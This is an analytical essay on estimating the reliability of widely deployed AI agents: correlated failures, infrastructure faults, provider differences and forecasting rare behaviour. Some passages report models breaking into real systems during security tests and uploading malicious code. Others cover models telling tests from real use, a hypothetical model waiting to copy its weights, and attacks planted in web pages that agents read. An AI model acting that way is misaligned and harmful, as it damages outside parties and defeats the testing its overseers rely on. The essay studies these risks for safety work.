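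Mistakes in marking can also look like shared failures. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined a program that marked eight answers from one model to each mathematical question. The program's mistakes had a correlation of 0.53 within a question, and they clustered most when answers contained notation it had trouble reading, such as fractions or square roots. A researcher relying on such a program could mistake the program's errors for the model's. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked for this and flagged 5.5% of their questions as possibly having a wrong official answer, but removing those questions changed the shared error only slightly.

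### How real tasks cluster

Runs on different tasks can be pooled only if the tasks are drawn independently, and in real work they seldom are. A customer may send the same kind of invoice every day, and a company may build thousands of prompts from one template. Questions about tax returns increase before the deadline, and a model that doesn't account for a change in the rules will give many of them the same wrong answer within a week.

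*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested models on school mathematics problems that a program generates by changing the names and numbers in 100 templates. Going from five versions of each template to ten reduced the standard error of a model's score by 6%, and going from ten to 20 reduced it by a further 3%. Adding more versions without limit would have reduced it by at most another 3.4%. Halving the error would take about 400 templates. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.4 between two versions of one problem, so 2,000 problems from 100 templates measure a model's score about as precisely as 230 separately written ones.

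That loss applies to claims about school mathematics in general. For a customer who will only ever use those 100 templates, in the same proportions, the templates are the whole population, so extra versions of each make the estimate more precise. The same applies to pooling across customers, where a new firm is like a new site.

The chemical study is an extreme case. Its nine substances, each submitted ten times to three models, produced 267 usable results. Tunctürk and colleagues put the effective sample size somewhere between nine and 267. The breakdown by substance shows that one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed all ten runs on three substances and made no mistakes on the other six, so nine runs of that model, one per substance, would have revealed as much as 90.

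Small correlations can matter for safety tests too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 harmful prompts without a harmful response are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, with less than a 5% chance of error. The test set AdvBench has 520 prompts, which is more than enough if they are approximately independent. If they came in groups of ten similar prompts, a correlation of just over 0.08 within each group would make them only as informative as fewer than 299 independent prompts.

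Records of commercial traffic hint at how much clustering there is. *DualMap* (2026) found that 76% of requests in a set from tool-using agents shared at least the first half of their prompt with an earlier request, mainly because of repeated standing instructions. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that most requests to a commercial service reused either almost all of an earlier prompt or almost none, and suggests that a few users sending similar material may explain the heavy prompt reuse on some models.

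These measurements compare the text of requests and don't show whether the requests fail together. Two requests can share 5,000 words of instructions but differ in the one line that decides whether the model gets it right. Requests from two customers may also depend on the same mistaken fact even if they have no words in common. Overlapping prompts are a reason to suspect that failures cluster, but the size of the correlation has to be estimated from the failures themselves.

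### The gap in evidence from deployed systems

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents built on the same base model or using the same tools may fail together, but adds that "empirical evidence for such failures in deployed systems remains limited". The experiments on missions, Hanabi, hazard codes and estimation all came after the report, which dates from February 2026, but none studied a deployed system doing its ordinary work.

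Applying these studies' numbers to other agents is risky. The estimation study used models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, most of them below 15 billion. The mission experiment also used small models, and its agents failed on more than a third of missions, a rate few customers would tolerate. The tasks were short and had a definite right answer, whereas an agent that works for hours can take many routes and recover from some mistakes. Random choices early in a long run might make copies behave less alike, or a shared weakness might stop every copy at the same step.

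More reliable agents also leave few failures to study. In a smaller part of the mission experiment, grok-4.5 went first and failed on only 33 of 1,901 missions. The second agent, still mistral-small-24b, failed on all 33 and on 80 others that grok-4.5 had handled correctly. Of the missions on which at least one agent failed, both failed on 29%, far below 90%, even though the odds ratio was higher than for two instances of one model. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against comparing the odds ratios, because the failure rates are so different and the estimate rests on so few cases.

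Ordinary operating logs may show whether failures cluster by customer or by week, if someone has recorded the failures. But they can't show whether another copy would have failed at the same task, because a deployed system usually does each task once. An operator could find out by sending a random sample of real tasks to a second copy, without acting on its answers, and marking both results. If the operator also recorded the customer and template for each task, the same sample would show how strongly failures cluster.

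## What millions of instances of one AI model can establish

An AI company can collect more operating experience in a day than most industrial products accumulate in their lifetimes. Suppose customers start 10 million agent runs a day on one release of a model, and after 60 days nobody has recorded a particular kind of failure, such as an agent deleting files it had no permission to touch. Dividing 3.0 by the 600 million runs gives an upper bound of five failures per billion runs at 95% confidence.

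At that rate, the service would still average one such failure every 20 days. Even this assumes that someone records every failure, that the tasks are independent and that nothing changes.

### Failures that nobody records

If people notice and record only a share d of the failures, the record limits d × p, so the bound on p becomes 3.0/(nd). If they record one failure in 100, the bound rises to 500 per billion runs, or about five failures a day.

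AI systems often fail without visible signs. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analysed 150 incidents in systems built from several AI components. In 51% of them, the system kept producing output that passed every health check but was wrong. These silent failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The sample is weighted towards a few open-source projects, and it includes only incidents whose cause someone eventually found.

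Ignoring the last 4.2 days of the 60 to allow for late detection raises the bound only from 5.0 to 5.4 per billion. Failures that nobody ever finds matter much more. The operator can estimate their share only by looking for them, for example by planting known failures in the logs and counting how many the reviewers catch. Alternatively, a reviewer could examine 10,000 randomly chosen runs. If the review is thorough and finds nothing, the failure rate is below three in 10,000. This bound doesn't depend on users' reports, but it is 60,000 times as high as five in a billion.

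### Clusters, days and releases

Suppose the 600 million runs come from 60,000 customers, each of whom sent 10,000 runs of one kind of task. With a correlation of 0.1 between a customer's runs, the effective sample is about 600,000 runs and the bound is five per million runs, 1,000 times weaker than before.

For a new customer, the record shows only that the agent regularly fails for fewer than one customer in 20,000. For existing customers who keep sending the same work, the average failure rate is still below about five per billion, if the runs are otherwise independent.

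The allowances for clustering and for poor recording don't simply multiply. If the agent failed on a tenth of one customer's 10,000 runs, recording one in 100 of those 1,000 failures would still produce about ten reports.

For events that reach every instance at once, the relevant exposure is calendar time, which is 60 days. The bound is 3.0/60 events a day, or one every 20 days. Single failures have the same bound, but one of these events can affect far more runs. If they occurred at that rate and each made every run fail for an hour, each would spoil about 417,000 runs, and the failure rate per run would be two in 1,000. The record also covers only two months of the year, so it may not include a tax deadline or a clock change.

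The next release needs its own evidence. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) holds that a reliability claim must rest on results for the exact configuration in use, and that when a prompt, tool, policy or model changes, the operator should document the change and retest whatever it affects. At 10 million runs a day, a new release passes 600,000 runs in under an hour and a half, enough for a bound of five per million if the runs are independent. Getting back to five per billion takes another 60 days.

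| Reading of the record | Amount of evidence | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, every failure recorded | 600 million runs | 5 failures per billion runs |
| Independent runs, one failure in 100 recorded | Equivalent to 6 million runs | 5 per 10 million runs |
| Clusters of 10,000 runs with a correlation of 0.1 | Equivalent to 600,000 runs | 5 per million runs |
| Events that reach every instance | 60 days | One event every 20 days |
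| Next release after its first day | 10 million runs in one day | 3 per 10 million runs, and three shared events a day |

### One model on different hardware

All of these figures treat the instances as identical. They have the same weights, but the weights are only part of what produces an answer. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults in this machinery made some of Claude's answers worse, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes:

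- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for a different context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A wrong setting on TPU servers corrupted some output. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week.
- A hidden fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the TPUs, interfered with the choice of the next token. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

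The rate of misrouting depended heavily on how customers reached the model. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic's account of the faults, puts the peak share of misrouted requests at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Pooling a month of clean runs on Vertex AI would have revealed little about the fault affecting customers of Anthropic's own service. The failures also clustered by user, because the routing was "sticky" and a user whose request had gone to the wrong kind of server was likely to be sent there again.

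The faults were hard to find despite the large volume of traffic. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying that its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users' reports did not point to any one cause.

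### One open model from different providers

Anyone may host an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, so customers can often buy the same model from 20 or more companies. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) checked 31 such services for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They collected answers from each service and from Meta's published weights, and measured how often two answers to the same prompt had the same token in the same position. If a service's answers resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the original weights, the service's model is probably not the same as the original in practice.

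Eleven of the 31 services produced different output from Meta's weights. A test that wrongly flags 5% of faithful services would have produced only one or two false alarms. The output of a few services was further from the original than a different model's would have been. Different output is not necessarily worse, since a provider might only have added a watermark.

*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) measured accuracy at 19 services offering OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. Thirteen ran it at its reference precision and gave almost the same distribution of answers. The other six used quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save money. On average, they scored 5.5 percentage points lower on one set of mathematics problems and 9 points lower on AIME 2025, a difference of fewer than three of that test's 30 problems. The result suggests that most of the loss came from rounding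 the weights, in which case the copies were not identical.

Copies with the same weights can still fail differently because of the software around them. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared providers of several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and found differences for every model. Some providers returned empty answers or cut them off early. When requests for gpt-oss-120B went to Amazon Bedrock through the intermediary OpenRouter, the setting for how long to reason was lost, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Newer models fared worse than established ones. The smaller gaps may be due to chance, because repeated runs of the same set-up can differ by several points.

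An agent's success also depends on its scaffold, the program that operates it and supplies its tools and standing instructions. Epoch AI reports that on a test of software repairs, changing the scaffold altered success by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, found widespread differences between its own service and other providers'. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the test suite it published in response. One test makes the model write very long answers, to expose memory faults and rounding damage that short tests miss. The full suite takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. A customer could use such a suite to decide which providers' records to pool, much as an engineer would check that two factories have the same sensors. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability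 and Identity* (2026) shows that an observer can also tell from the answers alone which of several known providers is serving a model.

### Changes around an unchanged model

A provider can also change how a model behaves without touching its weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a decline in its programming agent, Claude Code, to three changes in the product:

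- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. It reversed this on 7 April, after users said they preferred better answers.
- On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The program should have done this once per session but did it on every later turn, so the agent seemed forgetful. Engineers fixed this on 10 April.
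- On 16 April, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Together with other changes to the instructions, this made the agent's code worse, and the company withdrew it four days later.

Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Claude Code's configuration changed six times in under seven weeks, counting reversals, and the longest stretch without such a change was 22 days. A 60-day record from that spring would therefore have covered several different products under one name. At 10 million runs a day, 22 days without a failure would bound the failure rate at 14 per billion runs, but would not rule out shared events happening about once a week.

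The word limit shows how a developer can put too much trust in a period without observed problems. Anthropic had tested the new instruction internally for several weeks, seen no decline in its evaluations and felt confident. A wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. At a success rate of about 80%, reliably detecting a fall of three percentage points takes roughly 3,000 marked runs under each version. The service in the worked example would produce that many runs in less than a minute, but somebody would have to mark them.

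### An attack that works on one copy

A deployment record covers the inputs that users happened to send. An attacker chooses inputs because they cause failure, so a clean record is little evidence that the model will withstand a new attack.

Identical copies make an attacker's work easier, because the attacker can open an ordinary account, try thousands of prompts against one copy and use the best one against the others. If a prompt succeeds on 1% of attempts and the attacker plants it in a web page that 10,000 agents read, about 100 of them will follow it, provided their instructions and tools resemble those of the copy the attacker tested. The randomness in each run only determines which agents follow the prompt.

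*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested how agents cope with hazards of this kind by adding as many as four complications to tasks in nine simulated apps. One was an instruction hidden in a record that the agent had to read. Another was a message from someone who had no right to change the task, such as a friend who tells the agent to use a different password from the one the user chose. The other two were a temptation to change something in an app unrelated to the task and an error message that left unclear whether an action had gone through.

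With all four present, the average success rate across 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. For the stronger models, the message from an unauthorised person lowered success the most, though such a message may not come from an attacker.

Retrying a failed task rarely helped. Thirteen of the models tried each task four times. For 12 of them, the share of tasks completed at least once with all the hazards present was lower than the single-attempt success rate without them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 44% and 93%. An operator therefore can't count on other copies to succeed after a planted message has misled the first one.

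The tests put hazards where the agents would find them, so the results don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. Agents that read only a customer's internal documents may rarely encounter these hazards. But if the customer then lets the agents read outside email, their old record no longer describes the work they do.

### A mistake in the shared set-up

Sometimes the people running the copies make one error that affects all of them. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

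The misconfiguration was only one cause of the break-ins. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. Pan and colleagues likewise treat such incidents as failures at several levels: an open route out of the test environment, an agent that carried on past its limits, unauthorised effects on real systems and weak oversight of the test.

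A record of harmful outcomes from a million earlier runs in a properly sealed test environment would not have predicted these incidents, because the models could have behaved the same way, ignoring the same evidence, without harming anyone. A record of every attempt to reach an outside address would have been more useful, because it would have shown what the models would do if the seal failed.

As with Waymo's closed work zones, we can't calculate a failure rate from four incidents without knowing in how many tests a model could have reached the internet. Pan and colleagues recommend using accounts of AI incidents to classify causes, and calculating rates only when someone has recorded the exposure, such as hours of work or number of tool calls.

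### Behaviour that waits for the right conditions

A model may also have a tendency that shows only in situations it has rarely encountered. Suppose a fraction f of runs gives the agent a real chance to do something harmful, such as copying its own weights to an outside computer. After n clean runs, only about nf have tested the tendency, so the upper bound on the probability of harm, given the opportunity, is roughly 3.0/(nf).

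If one run in 10 million offers such an opportunity, the 600 million runs contain about 60 of them. The bound is then about 5% per opportunity, not five in a billion. If none of the runs offered the opportunity, there is no bound. This matters when the company later gives its agents wider permissions, because f, the share of runs that offer the opportunity, may then rise a thousandfold.

The relevant condition may be whether the model treats the situation as a test. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now distinguish more often between tests and real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Deployment records help here because a model working for a customer has less reason to act as if it were being tested. But ordinary customers seldom create the tempting situations that testers build on purpose, so deployment records contain few of them.

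An experiment by the UK AI Security Institute shows how hard it is to separate these influences. In a July 2026 test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the rate of attacks did not fall when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have attacked less because they behave better or because they are better at recognising tests, and more runs of the same scenario could not show which explanation is right.

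### Correlated automation failure

The 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes how many AI systems might fail together and cause a disaster. Training could produce systems that seek influence and behave well only as long as that helps them gain it. In this scenario, society comes to depend on these systems, and then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster pushes a few of them outside the conditions they were trained for, and they fail. Their failures make the shock worse, which pushes more systems into unfamiliar conditions. Christiano called this a correlated automation failure and thought that society might not recover from it.

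If this argument is right, we should expect a long good record before the disaster, so such a record is only weak evidence that the disaster won't happen. Christiano added that successfully fixing small failures might leave people with no medium-sized ones as a warning.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson read Christiano's essay as a claim about agents who stop serving the people they work for, and objected that the large economic literature on this problem gives little reason to expect worse failures from smarter agents. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) that this literature does not rule out Christiano's scenario but reveals little about it, partly because its models assume that contracts can be enforced.

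That exchange is mainly about motives, but the argument about correlated failures doesn't depend on them. AT&T's telephone switches, which have no motives, brought each other down in 1990. Shared weights make such a cascade more likely if one disturbance confuses every copy in the same way. Using a mixture of models and being able to carry on without AI would limit it. An operating record can provide evidence about such cascades if it includes disturbances of the relevant size. It is much less useful for testing whether a model is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave, because such a model would produce the same clean record as a well-behaved one.

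### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Developers want to know about rare failures before release, when they have thousands of test queries instead of billions of real ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the smaller scale to the larger. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows a bad behaviour each time it receives that query, rather than just recording whether the behaviour occurred.

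Estimating how likely a query is to produce a harmful answer gives information even when every test run ends well. A query that produces one once in 10,000 attempts and a query that does so once in a billion would both look harmless after a single try. To tell them apart, the researchers usually calculate the probability of a specific harmful answer from the model's token probabilities. They can also send the same query many times and count the harmful answers, which is slower but includes harmful answers in any wording.

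Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. It is a forecast of the worst query among n. Using a result from the statistics of extreme values, Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants. If the logarithm of the left side is plotted against the logarithm of n, the points lie on a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend it to larger n.

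Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. The value of −ln Q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third, as n rises tenfold. If it keeps falling by a third with each further tenfold increase, the forecast is:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
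| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 10 million | 16% |

Sending each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have produced no failures. That result would have given an upper bound of three failures per 1,000 queries, which allows 30,000 failures among 10 million. The fitted curve predicts only about 13. This forecast is far more informative than the bound, but it relies on the curve keeping its shape well beyond the test.

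### How well the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues checked the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a lognormal curve to all the test queries, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. The new method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

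Another experiment tested whether changing a model's standing instructions would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions, such as ones that made the model a health or sales assistant. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of five percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points when no instructions in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer needs the forecast. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model that picks a bad answer may not act on it.

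The study extrapolated by at most three powers of ten. Going from 1,000 test queries to the 600 million runs in the worked example would require almost six. To stay within the tested range, the developer would need about 600,000 test queries, all from the same distribution as the real ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users or attackers change their queries, and ten data points may not reveal a small group of unusually dangerous queries. The method forecasts what a larger sample of similar queries will contain, so it does not help with a new kind of attack or an opportunity that was absent from the test.

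### What scale does well

Like IBM's customers, the users of a large AI service together soon encounter failures that are rare and occur independently. If an agent makes a certain mistake once in 100 million runs, a customer with 1,000 runs a day would see it about once in 274 years. A service with 10 million runs a day would see it every ten days on average, and the chance of 60 days without it would be about 0.2%. Customers who have not seen the mistake benefit from the few who have, if those few report it.

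Near misses can give even earlier warning. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment. If it climbs from one in a million to one in 1,000 as new queries arrive, the company can act before any user receives a harmful answer. Using real queries also avoids much of the problem of choosing a representative test.

Once someone reports a failure, identical copies make it easier to investigate. Engineers can send the same request to a spare copy hundreds of times, removing one line of the instructions at a time to see when the failure stops. Anthropic used this approach to find the effect of its word limit, and it says users' reports and reproducible examples allowed it to identify all three problems in Claude Code.

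A repair can reach every copy of a model within days or hours, whereas a manufacturer with a faulty valve has to visit every plant. A bad change can spread just as fast, so Anthropic now plans gradual releases and waiting periods for changes that might make the model less capable. If detection times followed an exponential distribution with the 4.2-day average that Paul and Nandy found, a one-day wait would reveal about a fifth of the silent failures that occurred at the start, and a two-week wait would reveal 96%.
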